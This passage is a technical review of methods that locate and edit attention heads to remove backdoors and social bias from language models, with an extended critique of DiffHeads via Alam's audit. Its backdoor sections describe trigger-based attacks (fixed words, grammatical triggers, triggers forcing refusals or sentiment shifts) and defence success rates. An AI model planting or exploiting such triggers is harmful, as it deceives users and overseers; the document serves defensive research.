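AtPatch cannot reduce attention to a trigger whose column is already at or below its clean average, and it could increase it. In the double triangle that Bullwinkel and colleagues found in Llama, the request tokens attend very little to the trigger. If a request token's attention to a trigger token were 0.01 and the clean average for that position were 0.04, flagging the column would quadruple the trigger's weight.

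AtPatch has not been tried on text-generating models of this kind, and its design would need other changes first. A clean average for each position makes sense when position 12 is always the same field or the same corner of an image, but in a conversation, position 12 may hold a name in one prompt and a comma in the next. The maps also grow with the square of the prompt length, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens has 100 million cells per head and layer. Many fast implementations of attention save memory by never storing the full map, so the detector would have no map to read.

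## Can the responsible attention heads be found and edited?

Researchers can find attention heads whose removal or retraining weakens a backdoor or lowers a bias score, but these are not necessarily heads that attend too much to a trigger or a protected word. AtPatch changes one column of an attention map and leaves the rest of the head's computation alone. Most methods that work on heads change everything a head adds to the layer. They can be written by giving each head's output a multiplier $m_h$, called a head mask:

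$$x_i' = x_i + W_O\,[\,m_1 o_i^{(1)};\, m_2 o_i^{(2)};\, \dots;\, m_H o_i^{(H)}\,].$$

With every $m_h$ at 1 the model is unchanged, and setting one of them to 0 removes that head.

In this literature, a "bias head" is a head whose output raises some bias score, whatever it attends to. A head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights, so removing a head that gives "she" a weight of only 0.05 may reduce bias, while removing one that gives "Anna" a weight of 0.9 may only make the model worse at working out whom "she" refers to.

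### Backdoored heads that become alike

Jin and colleagues (AAAI 2026) found that heads' attention maps resemble one another more when a trigger is present. When an input makes the heads unusually similar, their defence uses that input to decide which heads to retrain. The user doesn't have to know the trigger, but the defence needs an input that contains it.

Each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gets a safety score:

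$$S^{\ell,h} = 1 - \Big[\alpha \max_{j\neq h}\cos\!\big(A^{\ell,h},A^{\ell,j}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{G^{\ell,h}}{G_{\max}}\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the head's similarity to the head it most resembles. In the second, $G$ measures importance by multiplying the head's output by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that output. $G_{\max}$ is the largest such value in the model. Heads that score below a threshold $\tau$ count as suspicious, and those above $1-\tau$ count as safe. Here are three invented heads, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.4$:

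| Head | Highest similarity | Relative importance | Safety score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.06 | Suspicious |
| B | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.48 | Neither |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.75 | Safe |

Head B could be an ordinary head that puts its weight on an attention sink. It resembles every other such head, but it writes almost nothing, so its importance is low and it is not classed as suspicious. The importance term therefore partly prevents sinks from being confused with triggers. The drawback is that a head that matters a great deal for the real task needs less similarity to be classed as suspicious.

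The repair has two steps, and both of them train the model. The first is alignment. The defence averages the attention maps of the safe heads and trains the suspicious heads to reproduce that average, while the safe heads stay frozen:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{suspicious}} \big\lVert A^{h} - \bar A_{\text{safe}} \big\rVert_F^2 .$$

The second step is to fine-tune the model on a small number of clean examples. The learning rate is 0.0002 for safe heads and 0.000005 for suspicious ones, so the suspicious heads hardly change and are less likely to relearn the backdoor. If necessary, the defence classifies the heads again and repeats both steps.

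The table shows attack success rates on SST-2 film reviews for a backdoor with fixed trigger words (BadNets) and one with a grammatical trigger (HiddenKiller). PURE is the older defence that removes heads.

| Model and trigger | No defence | PURE | Fine-tuning only | Alignment only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, words | 99.7% | 17.0% | 53.4% | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| BERT, grammar | 94.2% | 35.3% | 67.3% | 15.0% | 15.7% |
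| Llama 2 (7B), words | 88.7% | 33.5% | 56.2% | 23.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama 2 (7B), grammar | 83.3% | 40.2% | 62.5% | 24.4% | 20.2% |

Alignment accounts for most of the reduction in attack success, and fine-tuning restores most of the accuracy that alignment loses. In BERT with trigger words, accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.7% to 83.4% after alignment alone and returned to 91.1% after both steps. Fine-tuning alone nearly halved attack success in this case, and on a news classification task it cut the rate for the same kind of backdoor from 99.1% to 39.2%, although Jin and colleagues write that fine-tuning alone reduced attack success only slightly.

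BERT's 11.2% is about as low as it could go, because the repaired model also gets 9% of clean reviews wrong. On the four-class news task, ordinary mistakes would account for only about 3%, but the rate after the repair was 9.9%.

The damage from alignment is expected because every suspicious head has to copy the same average map. A head that linked verbs to their objects, for example, would lose that pattern. Perfect alignment would also make the suspicious heads identical, which is the sign the method uses to detect a backdoor.

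The defence also worked on text-generation backdoors in Llama 2 and Mistral. When the trigger made the model refuse requests, attack success fell from 89–99% to 9–15%. When the trigger changed the sentiment of the answer, attack success fell less, to 17–26%. For five of the six sentiment backdoors, a competing defence, GraCeFul, left a lower attack success rate. Jin and colleagues suggest that a change in tone affects word choices throughout the answer without concentrating attention in one place.

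### Pruning heads without seeing the trigger

PURE, which Zhao, Xu and Yuan presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, is meant for people who download a pretrained language model and fine-tune it for their own task. It first prunes some attention heads, then normalizes the attention weights of the rest. According to Jin and colleagues, it prunes the heads whose attention varies little.

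This rule fits what Lyu and colleagues found in BERT. Many of the heads whose attention drifted to the trigger normally focused on separators, so their attention would vary little across clean reviews. But most separator heads did not drift. Low variation can therefore suggest which heads can be removed with little harm to the model, but it doesn't show which of them carry the backdoor.

PURE's weaker results against the grammatical trigger are consistent with its dependence on concentrated attention. But the team that reported them was promoting a rival method, and PURE's original developers might have tuned it better.

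Pruning is also risky when a backdoor shares heads with ordinary behaviour. For example, Lasnier and colleagues connected some heads with both ordinary French text and a trigger that switches the model to French. Removing those heads might disable the backdoor but damage the model's French.

### Scoring every head with one gradient

Biased behavior needs no trigger, so researchers score heads on sentences about different groups of people. The method that takes the least compute, from *Bias A-head?* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2023), calculates how a bias measure changes with each head's mask.

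Their measure was the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT. It compares the vectors that the model produces for stereotyped words such as "emotional" with its vectors for feminine words $A$ and masculine words $B$:

$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b), \qquad \text{SEAT} = \frac{\big|\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)\big|}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)} .$$

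$X$ contains words stereotyped as female and $Y$ words stereotyped as male. If both sets are equally close to feminine and masculine words, SEAT is zero. A head's bias score is then

$$b_h = \frac{\partial\,\text{SEAT}}{\partial m_h} .$$

A score of 0.05 means removing the head should lower SEAT by about 0.05, provided the effect is linear from $m_h = 1$ to $m_h = 0$. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all heads.

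In BERT, 45 of the 144 heads had positive scores. Yang and colleagues removed different groups of heads and measured SEAT again. They also measured pseudo-perplexity, a version of perplexity for models like BERT that fill in missing words.

| Heads removed | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| 3 with the lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
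| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

The scores identify heads that affect SEAT, since removing the top three lowered it and removing three random heads did not. Language quality fell only slightly, and results on a standard set of language-understanding tasks hardly changed. But the top three heads account for only a tenth of the measured bias. Removing the other 42 brought no further improvement and made pseudo-perplexity 41% worse than in the original model. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to the intact model, so it poorly predicts the effect of removing dozens of heads together.

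A second measure, based on the probabilities that BERT gives to "he" and "she", was less consistent. Removing the top 20 heads reduced the association of gender with mathematics and the arts from 1.23 to 0.71. The association with career and family stayed at about 1.39, and removing all 45 heads raised it to 1.57.

Yang and colleagues also examined what the biased heads attend to. They took 500 sentences from a Reddit forum that linked a gender with its stereotype, such as "women are emotional", and replaced "women" with "men". In one biased head, the attention from "emotional" to the gender word fell from 0.0167 to 0.0073 (weights are rescaled and leave out separators and punctuation). Averaged over the 500 sentences, the biased heads gave the gender word more weight in the stereotyped version, while the other heads showed no significant difference.

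This is evidence of a link between bias and attention weights, but not of over-attention in Weng and colleagues' sense. The weights in the example are tiny. The average difference is also small compared with its variation between sentences, at about 0.14 standard deviations (calculated from the reported test statistic of 3.18 for 500 pairs). Yang and colleagues warn against treating a large weight as a sign of bias, because a head that strongly connects gender words to other words may be linking a pronoun to the word it refers to.

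### Removing heads one at a time

A more direct way to score a head is to remove it and see what happens. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, did this for six text-generating models. The method, FASP, gives each head two scores:

$$z_{\text{bias}}(h) = \text{bias}_{\text{with }h} - \text{bias}_{\text{without }h}, \qquad z_{\text{ppl}}(h) = \text{ppl}_{\text{with }h} - \text{ppl}_{\text{without }h} .$$

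To measure bias, the researchers gave the model prompts that mention different groups and used a BERT classifier to rate the toxicity of the text it generated. They calculated bias without using attention weights, by adding up how far each group's toxicity was from the average over groups. If a model's continuations score 0.6 for a prompt about a trans father and 0.8 for one about a gay father, the average is 0.7 and the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

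FASP first exempts the heads that matter most for perplexity from pruning (30% of all heads in five of the six models). It then removes the heads with the highest bias scores from the rest. Without this exemption, the lowest bias scores often came with unacceptable perplexity. FASP does no fine-tuning afterward, so the remaining weights don't change.

Gender bias fell by 8% in Llama 2 and by 19% to 39.5% in the other five models. Zayed and colleagues describe the loss of language quality as slight and show it only in graphs. A later study ran FASP on the same models, choosing the number of heads that gave the lowest bias. Perplexity rose by a third in GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-Neo model, rose by 11% to 20% in three others, and did not rise in Llama 2.

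In the three models the researchers checked, heads' bias scores for gender, race, nationality and sexual orientation were positively correlated. One head in GPT-2 was among the most harmful for all five biases they studied. However, scores for religion had either no correlation or a slight negative correlation with the others, and removing heads to reduce gender bias slightly increased religious bias in DistilGPT-2.

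Scoring heads separately misses how they work together. If either of two heads is enough to produce the same stereotype, removing only one changes nothing. Both therefore get a bias score of zero and FASP keeps them, although removing both would have helped. Two heads can also each be harmless to remove alone, even though removing both would hurt the model's performance.

### Searching over sets of heads

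*Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) searches for whole sets of heads. Llama 2 has 1,024 heads and so $2^{1024}$ possible sets. Measuring the bias and perplexity of a single set takes about 13 minutes on one graphics processor.

They therefore trained two small neural networks to predict bias and perplexity from the list of removed heads, one for each measure. For Llama 2, they collected training data by removing 27,493 random sets of heads and measuring bias and perplexity each time. The networks need 0.34 milliseconds per set, so the search can try about 32 million sets in the three hours allowed.

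The search uses simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse solution so as not to get stuck:

1. Start from a random set of heads to remove, and predict its cost, a weighted sum of bias and perplexity.
2. Add or drop one head and predict the cost again.
3. If the cost has fallen, keep the change. If it has risen by $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
4. Lower the "temperature" $T$ a little and repeat.

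The search accepts a change that raises the cost by 0.1 with a probability of 61% at a temperature of 0.2, but only 14% at 0.05. It therefore ranges widely at first and settles near a good set as the temperature falls. The researchers then remove the best set from the real model and measure the actual bias and perplexity. Like FASP, this method does not fine-tune the language model.

| Model | Gender bias: original | FASP | Attention Pruning | Perplexity: original | FASP | Attention Pruning |
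|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 | 0.310 | 0.288 | 65.3 | 78.2 | 74.9 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402 | 0.270 | 0.255 | 43.6 | 58.1 | 52.1 |
| GPT-Neo (125M) | 0.399 | 0.221 | 0.241 | 35.6 | 47.2 | 41.9 |
| GPT-Neo (1.3B) | 0.435 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 17.4 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 0.446 | 0.288 | 0.264 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.400 | 0.342 | 0.316 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Bias fell most in GPT-J, by 41%, while perplexity rose by 13%. In Llama 2, bias fell by 21% and perplexity rose by 6%. Attention Pruning did better than FASP on both measures in four of the six models, though often by a small margin. In GPT-2, for instance, the two methods' bias scores differ by 0.015, less than the standard deviation between runs.

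Dasu and colleagues also removed random heads, up to 20% of the total, and reported the best result. In GPT-2 this gave a bias of 0.292 and a perplexity of 56.3, not far from FASP's 0.270 and 58.1. For this model at least, removing many different sets of heads lowers the bias score, which weakens the idea that a particular few are responsible. In the smaller GPT-Neo model, random removal gave the lowest bias in the whole comparison, 0.168, but with a perplexity of 54 million, so the score was low because the model wrote gibberish about every group.

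Preparing the search, which meant collecting roughly 27,000 examples and training the two networks, took about 1,900 hours of GPU time. Scoring each of Llama 2's heads separately would take about 220 hours, at 13 minutes per measurement. A gradient method like that of Yang and colleagues needs only one forward and one backward pass, but it computes a different measure.

### Removing only part of a head

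Zeroing a head also removes whatever useful work it does. ROBIN, a method from *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, instead subtracts only the part of a head's output that changes with gender. It does this while the model runs, without fine-tuning.

ROBIN takes up to 400 pairs of sentences that differ only in their pronouns. For each pair, it records the head's output at the pronoun, once for "he" and once for "she", and subtracts one from the other. If gender always shifted the output in the same direction, one direction would describe all these differences. In practice they point several ways, so ROBIN uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main directions in a set of vectors, and keeps the top four. With these directions as the rows of a matrix $V_h$, the edited output is

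$$o_h' = o_h - V_h^{\top}V_h\,o_h .$$

Suppose a head outputs two numbers. The first changes with gender, and the second indicates which noun the pronoun refers to. If the output is (3, 2), ROBIN changes it to (0, 2), whereas zeroing the head gives (0, 0). A head in BERT outputs 64 numbers, so removing four directions leaves the other 60 unchanged.

ROBIN ranks heads by a sensitivity score that is averaged over both versions of every sentence and doesn't compare the two. A head that helps predict pronouns of either gender would therefore rank high even if it treated both genders alike, and it would be a particularly bad head to remove entirely.

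The pilot study covered four small models. Its main measure, the WinoBias gap, is the average difference, in percentage points, between the model's confidence in "he" and in "she" in sentences about occupations. The table shows the results of editing 20 heads. For the comparison, the researcher zeroed the top 20 heads by average gradient, which overlapped heavily with the heads ROBIN selected.

| Model | Gap: original | Heads zeroed | ROBIN | Language-modelling loss: original | Heads zeroed | ROBIN |
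|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| BERT | 46.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 126.2 | 311.9 | 135.3 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 71.4 | 96.3 | 75.6 |

"Loss" here means perplexity for the GPT models and pseudo-perplexity for the BERT models, so losses are not comparable between the two families. ROBIN closed less of the gap than zeroing heads did in the two distilled models and slightly more in the other two, but it raised loss much less in all four, by at most 7.2%. Zeroing more than doubled loss in DistilGPT-2. Zeroing some other numbers of heads raised GPT-2's loss as much as eightfold, so removing more heads does not always do more harm. ROBIN made the models 7% to 11% slower.

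The gap measurements overstate the method's effect because ROBIN chose the heads, estimated the four directions and tested the result on the same collection of sentences. Subtracting what distinguishes "he" from "she" in those sentences will naturally make the model respond more similarly to them. On StereoSet, a separate test in which 50% means no preference, the preference for stereotyped sentences increased slightly, from 54.8% to 55.8% for BERT and from 60.2% to 61.7% for GPT-2. The researcher therefore treats the study as preliminary and calls for separate data at each stage.

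There is also no test of whether the edited models can still use gender when they should, for example to work out whom "she" refers to. Occasional mistakes of this kind would barely change the loss on general Wikipedia text.

### Do the same heads matter in other situations?

In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tested whether an edit carries over from one situation to another. Unlike FASP and Attention Pruning, their method selected heads by how much each head attended to the words that reveal the protected attribute. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct prompts in which a user asks how much to offer a seller for a product. Only the seller's name changed, for example from Hunter Becker to Jamal Washington, and the model suggested lower offers to sellers with names associated with Black people.

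Each head's score is the largest weight that any later token gives to any token of the name:

$$S_h = \max_{i\,\in\,\text{later tokens},\; j\,\in\,\text{name}} A^{(h)}_{ij} .$$

The researchers averaged this score separately over Black-associated and white-associated names. They took the 40 heads that scored highest for Black names, excluded any that were also among the top five for white names, and zeroed the value vectors of those that remained. For comparison, they removed individual neurons chosen by their activations and weights.

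The selection rule can pick heads that do not attend more to Black names. A head that ranked tenth for both groups would be on the list, because the rule excludes only the top five heads for white names. The list still has at least 35 heads, and many of them probably attend to names of every kind. Removing them may reduce bias by making the model less sensitive to the name, which a user could also achieve by deleting the name from the prompt.

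Ma and colleagues measured bias as the difference between the average prices for the two groups, divided by the standard deviation. The original model's bias was −0.59. They chose which parts to remove in three ways: using the test prompt itself, using prompts about nine other products, and using nine prompts about different situations, such as finance, skiing or tax preparation. In the second and third cases, they removed only the parts that all nine prompts identified.

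| Parts removed | Chosen on the same prompt | Chosen on other products | Chosen on other situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | −0.17 | −0.31 | −0.57 |
| Neurons | +0.07 | −0.20 | −0.37 |

Removing heads chosen using the test prompt itself eliminated 71% of the bias. The reduction was 47% with heads chosen using other products and only 3% with heads chosen using other situations. Removing neurons reduced the bias more in all three cases, including by 37% when the neurons were chosen using other situations. At least 98% of the answers remained within the original model's range of prices, but this measures only whether the answers were plausible, not general language quality.

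In contrast, Dasu and colleagues found that removing heads for gender bias also lowered bias by race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models. The results may differ because Ma's tests varied the situation for the same group, while Dasu's compared groups on a single task, continuing a short prompt without toxic language. A head could affect the toxicity of text about many groups and still have little effect on how a model prices a car.

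The selected neurons also differed between situations. Only about 12% to 16% of those selected for another situation were also selected for a given product. Most of the selected neurons were in the feed-forward layers, so much of this bias may lie outside attention. Ma and colleagues conclude that whoever deploys a model for a particular purpose is better placed to correct its bias than its developer, and that the law should assign responsibility accordingly.

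However, their method may understate how well an edit can carry over. Requiring a head to appear on all nine lists is very strict when the situations differ, so the last edit may have failed partly because it removed too few. A fairer test would average each head's score over the nine situations and remove a fixed number of heads, such as the top 35.

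## Does a better fairness score after head removal mean less bias?

A better fairness score after head removal does not by itself show that a model is less biased. The model may now refuse more questions, or its answers may be too garbled to count as unfair. The selection method may also have chosen heads based on the prompt's wording instead of the bias. The most detailed study of these problems is a 2026 audit of one method, DiffHeads.

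### How DiffHeads works

*DIFFHEADS* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025; later published in Findings of ACL 2026) first compared two ways of prompting eight language models to choose between two groups, for example by saying whether men or women are more trustworthy. One prompt told the model to answer directly, without reasoning. The other asked it to think step by step, which is called chain-of-thought prompting.

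Another language model then judged each answer as fair or unfair. It was instructed to label an answer fair if the tested model refused to choose or gave a fair explanation, and unfair if the tested model picked a group or said something prejudiced. On average, 51.8% of direct answers were judged unfair, compared with 9.4% of step-by-step answers. These rates largely measure how often the tested model commits to one group. The judge even marked an answer unfair for saying that research shows women are more likely to take on caregiving.

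Han and colleagues proposed that a few "bias heads" produce the unfair direct answers and stay mostly dormant during step-by-step reasoning. To find them, they give each head $h$ a score for every answer:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\Big[\big(W_{O,h}\,o_{r,h}\big)^{\top}\bar v\Big]_+^2 .$$

$R$ is the set of tokens in the answer, $W_{O,h}\,o_{r,h}$ is the vector the head adds at token $r$, and $\bar v$ is a reference vector averaged from the answer's own tokens. The plus sign sets negative values to zero. If a head's products with the reference vector are 2, −1 and 0 over three tokens, its score is (2² + 0 + 0)/3, or about 1.3. A high score means that the head adds vectors pointing in the general direction of the answer, whichever words it attends to, so the score is not evidence of over-attention.

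DiffHeads standardises the scores within each layer and lists the top heads for unfair answers and for fair answers. Heads that appear only on the unfair list are the bias heads, and DiffHeads sets their outputs to zero while the model runs. The table shows the share of unfair answers to direct questions in two models. In the two-turn version, the question arrives in two messages. The last column shows the share for the original model when it is asked to think step by step.

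| Model and dialogue | Original | Random heads masked | DiffHeads | Step-by-step prompt, no masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), one turn | 57.9% | 68.1% | 28.5% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), one turn | 31.7% | 27.7% | 10.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), two turns | 47.5% | 65.9% | 18.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), two turns | 83.1% | 85.3% | 53.6% | 5.9% |

Han and colleagues report that masking cut unfair answers overall by 49.4% when the model answered directly and by 40.3% when it reasoned step by step. In three of the four cases, however, simply asking the model to reason step by step worked better than masking.

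With DiffHeads, Llama's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 52.1% on a test of general knowledge and from 86.3% to 82.1% on school mathematics. Qwen lost about two points on each, despite the abstract's claim that DiffHeads does not harm the model's usefulness.

A preliminary experiment also fits poorly with the idea of dormant heads. When the researchers masked the supposed bias heads in Qwen's final layer, unfairness changed by up to 18 points for direct answers and up to 60 for step-by-step ones. If the heads were dormant during step-by-step answers, masking them should have had less effect there. The researchers measured only the size of the change, but they describe it as a rise in unfairness. Removing bias heads should have reduced unfairness.

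### Do the head scores track bias?

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) rebuilt the method for the same two models, using 60 questions in both prompt styles to choose the heads and 80 other questions to test them. The prompts also gave the model a role to play, which made it much more likely to choose a group. In a separate test on Qwen, the unfairness rate was 0.967 with the role and 0.180 without it.

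Alam replaced the judge with rules applied to the first 250 characters of each answer. The rules label an answer unfair if it commits to one group, fair if it declines or hedges, and unclassifiable otherwise. The unfairness rate excludes unclassifiable answers.

The difference between prompt styles replicated. On Qwen, 48 of 60 direct answers were unfair, compared with 9 of the 40 step-by-step answers that the rules could classify, a gap of 0.575. On Llama, the gap was 0.611. The rules could not classify many step-by-step answers, but that cannot explain the difference, because even if all 20 of Qwen's unclassified answers had been unfair, the total would have been 29 of 60.

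To find out what the head scores measure, Alam compared each head's average score in unfair answers with its average in fair ones, which gave one number per head (784 for Qwen). Alam then repeated this with the same answers, comparing long ones with short ones instead. The two lists of numbers had a correlation of −0.950 on Qwen and −0.768 on Llama, so heads that scored higher in unfair answers usually scored lower in long ones. Nine of Qwen's top ten "bias heads" were also among the ten heads whose scores were highest in short answers relative to long ones.

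An answer that picks a group can be a single word, such as "men", while a refusal to pick one usually includes an explanation. DiffHeads might therefore have found heads that are active in short answers.

To test this, Alam added two prompts to separate length from fairness. One asked for a choice followed by a detailed explanation, and the other asked for a single short sentence. The prompts produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which had been scarce in the original data. Alam kept the ten selected heads fixed and calculated how their scores correlated with length and with the unfair label. Based on the numbers of answers, this test appears to have used Qwen.

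| Prompt | Classified answers | Correlation with length | Correlation with unfair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60 | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step by step | 40 | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | 60 | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | +0.725 |

If the heads mainly tracked length, the correlation with length should be strongly negative for every prompt, but it is so only for direct answers. Alam treats the short-sentence prompt as decisive because length explained only 1% of the variation in scores there. But those answers averaged 10 tokens, and a link with length is hard to detect when length varies so little. A comparison between prompts is more convincing. The prompt's estimated effect on the score was positive for short sentences of about 10 tokens, negative for detailed answers of about 165, and positive again for step-by-step answers of about 384, a pattern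 that length alone could not produce.

The correlations with the unfair label are positive for every prompt, which seems to favour DiffHeads. However, an answer can hardly be labelled unfair without naming a group. Alam's figures for the short-sentence prompt give these counts:

| | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The label and the presence of a group name agree in 59 of 60 answers, a correlation of 0.95. A head that helps the model write the word "men" would therefore get almost the same score as a head that encodes a prejudice about men. Separating the two would require fair answers that name a group, such as "men and women are equally trustworthy", not just more data of the same kind.

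The prompt was the best single predictor of the head score. Which of the four prompts the model received explained 64% of the variation in scores, while length and the fairness label together explained 52%. Han and colleagues put every question to the model in both styles and argue that this rules out the prompt as an explanation. Doing so balances the questions, but the fair and unfair sets still contain different mixtures of prompts. In Alam's data from Qwen, 48 of the 57 unfair answers came from direct prompts and 31 of the 43 fair answers came from step-by-step prompts, so comparing unfair with fair answers largely means comparing the two prompt styles.

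Alam could not identify which feature of the prompts matters because they differ in wording, instruction position and answer format. Comparing fair and unfair answers to the same prompt would remove this problem. Another option is to compare the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers, which also keeps their length the same.

### Removing the selected heads

Even if the scores mix up several things, removing the selected heads could still reduce bias, so Alam tested that. The DiffHeads paper doesn't specify how many heads to list or which layer the reference vector comes from. Alam listed the top 20 heads for each label, which left 10 to remove, and tried taking the reference vector either from the final layer or from the same layer as the head. On Qwen, the two methods had only 2 of their 10 selected heads in common.

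| Model | Reference vector | Unfairness before | Unfairness after | Unclassifiable answers (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Final layer | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Same layer | 0.762 | 0.873 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Same layer | 0.708 | 0.795 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Final layer | 0.708 | 0.582 | 25 |

Unfairness rose in the first three cases, but the rise was significant only in the second, where eight answers changed from fair to unfair and none changed in the other direction. In the last case, unfairness appeared to fall by 0.127, but 31% of the answers were unclassifiable. Alam had set a limit of 20% and excluded this result.

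Alam's results also don't support Han and colleagues' hypothesis that the bias heads are in the last layer. In Alam's main version, the final four layers of Qwen contained 7% of the total preference for unfair answers, half of what an even spread would give, and the result for Llama was similar. With the final-layer reference vector, Qwen's share was close to an even spread.

To test how much the choice of heads mattered, Alam also removed ten random sets of heads from each model, choosing each set by swapping every selected head for another from the same layer. Excluding sets that produced too many unclassifiable answers, the unfairness rate ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 on Qwen and from 0.603 to 0.886 on Llama.

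With a range that wide, one random set is a poor basis for comparison. The first Qwen selection, with a rate of 0.775, would appear to have reduced unfairness by 22 points compared with the random set at 1.000, but to have increased it by 13 points compared with the set at 0.641. The reductions of 21 to 30 points that Han and colleagues report are still larger than any that Alam's random sets produced. Chance alone may therefore not explain them, but the two studies used different questions, prompts and judges.

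Finding no improvement is informative only if the test could have detected one, so Alam reversed the selection and removed ten heads that ranked highly for fair answers but not for unfair ones. This turned 8 refusals into choices on Qwen and 13 on Llama, with no changes in the opposite direction. The probability of such a one-sided result by chance, combined over both models, was about 0.00003, so the test can detect an effect of removing this many heads.

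It is less clear that the scores found special refusal heads in Qwen, because under an earlier version of the labelling rules, five of the nine usable random sets also turned at least seven refusals into choices. Two others turned eight and nine choices into refusals without losing any refusals, which shows that the test can detect a fall in unfairness as well as a rise.

### When broken text counts as fair

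Removing heads can damage a model's writing, and a damaged answer may fail to name either group clearly. Counting such answers as "not unfair" makes the damage look like an improvement. Alam's results on an earlier set of 100 questions show this. Qwen chose a group in 98 of them before Alam removed a random set of heads.

| | Unfair | Fair | Unclassifiable | Unfair, out of all answers | Unfair, out of classified answers |
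|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 2 | 0 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Random heads removed | 80 | 2 | 18 | 80.0% | 97.6% |

After head removal, the unfairness rate appears to drop by 18 points when measured over all 100 answers, but it is almost unchanged among the answers that can be classified. The number of fair answers is the same as before. An automatic check found faults such as doubled words ("the the north") in 34 of the answers after removal and in none before.

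Leaving out unclassifiable answers does not always solve the problem. In the Llama result that leaves them out, 32 of the 55 classified answers were unfair, a rate of 0.582. The rate would have been 0.40 if the 25 unclassifiable answers had all been fair, and 0.71, almost exactly the original rate, if they had all been unfair. The true rate could be anywhere in that range.

Alam calls this result "breakage rather than debiasing", but the evidence for breakage is weaker than in the Qwen example. The automatic check flagged only one of the 80 Llama answers as broken, although it misses some kinds of damage. Answers that the rules can't classify aren't necessarily gibberish, either. Alam read a sample of 120 answers from both models and could classify 8 of the 11 that the rules could not as fair or unfair. The Llama result therefore doesn't support a claim of debiasing or a confident claim that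 the model broke down.

DiffHeads could have the same problem, since its judge must label each answer "Fair" or "Unfair" and has no label for broken text. An answer that trails off without choosing a group might well pass as fair. The masked models still solved most of the mathematics problems, so they had not collapsed completely, but they may still have written broken answers to the fairness questions. Counting the broken answers to those questions would show how often this happened.

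Other studies of head removal contain similar warnings. Zayed and colleagues found that removing random heads often led to "model collapse". In the comparison by Dasu and colleagues, removing random heads and removing the heads with the smallest weights both lowered the smaller GPT-Neo model's bias score by ruining its text. The second method gave a bias of 0.193, better than the 0.241 from Attention Pruning, but a perplexity of 5.2 million. Alam reports that Dasu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that degenerate text tends to score as less biased.

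### What better tests would include

Alam recommends several checks for methods that score and remove heads:

- Build a second set of head scores from the same answers using a rival explanation, such as length, and compare it with the fairness scores.
- If a rival explanation fits, run an experiment that separates it from fairness. On correlations alone, Alam would have blamed length.
- Remove at least ten random sets of heads matched to the selected set, and report the whole range of results.
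- Check the quality of the text on the fairness questions themselves, and state how unclassifiable answers enter the score.
- Where possible, remove heads selected for the opposite label to confirm that the test can detect an effect.

These checks are sensible even if Alam is wrong about DiffHeads, and the audit does have limits. It is a preprint by a single author, who also did all the manual labelling. It used 60 questions to select heads, whereas Han and colleagues collected 2,516, and it compressed both models to 4-bit precision, which may change the head scores. Alam also had to guess details missing from the DiffHeads paper and did not check the reconstruction against the original code. Running that code with matched random sets and a third label for broken text would be a more direct test. Han and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply as of October 2026.

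Alam tested only one method, so applying the criticism to others relies mainly on reasoning. Methods that compare pairs of fixed sentences avoid the problem of answer length. But when the pairs differ only in a pronoun, like those in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, the pronoun is also the gender label, so a head that only recognises "she" could look like one that stereotypes women.

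A more informative test would check whether the edited model still recognises the groups but relies less on stereotypes about them. Shan and Mueller did this in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, using tasks that link demographic groups with names, professions and education levels. They switched off selected sparse-autoencoder features, rather than whole heads, in the language model Gemma-2-9B. This reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions, and the model still recognised the groups behind names as accurately as before. This suggests that editing a model's internals can reduce at least some biases without removing its ability to recognise the groups.

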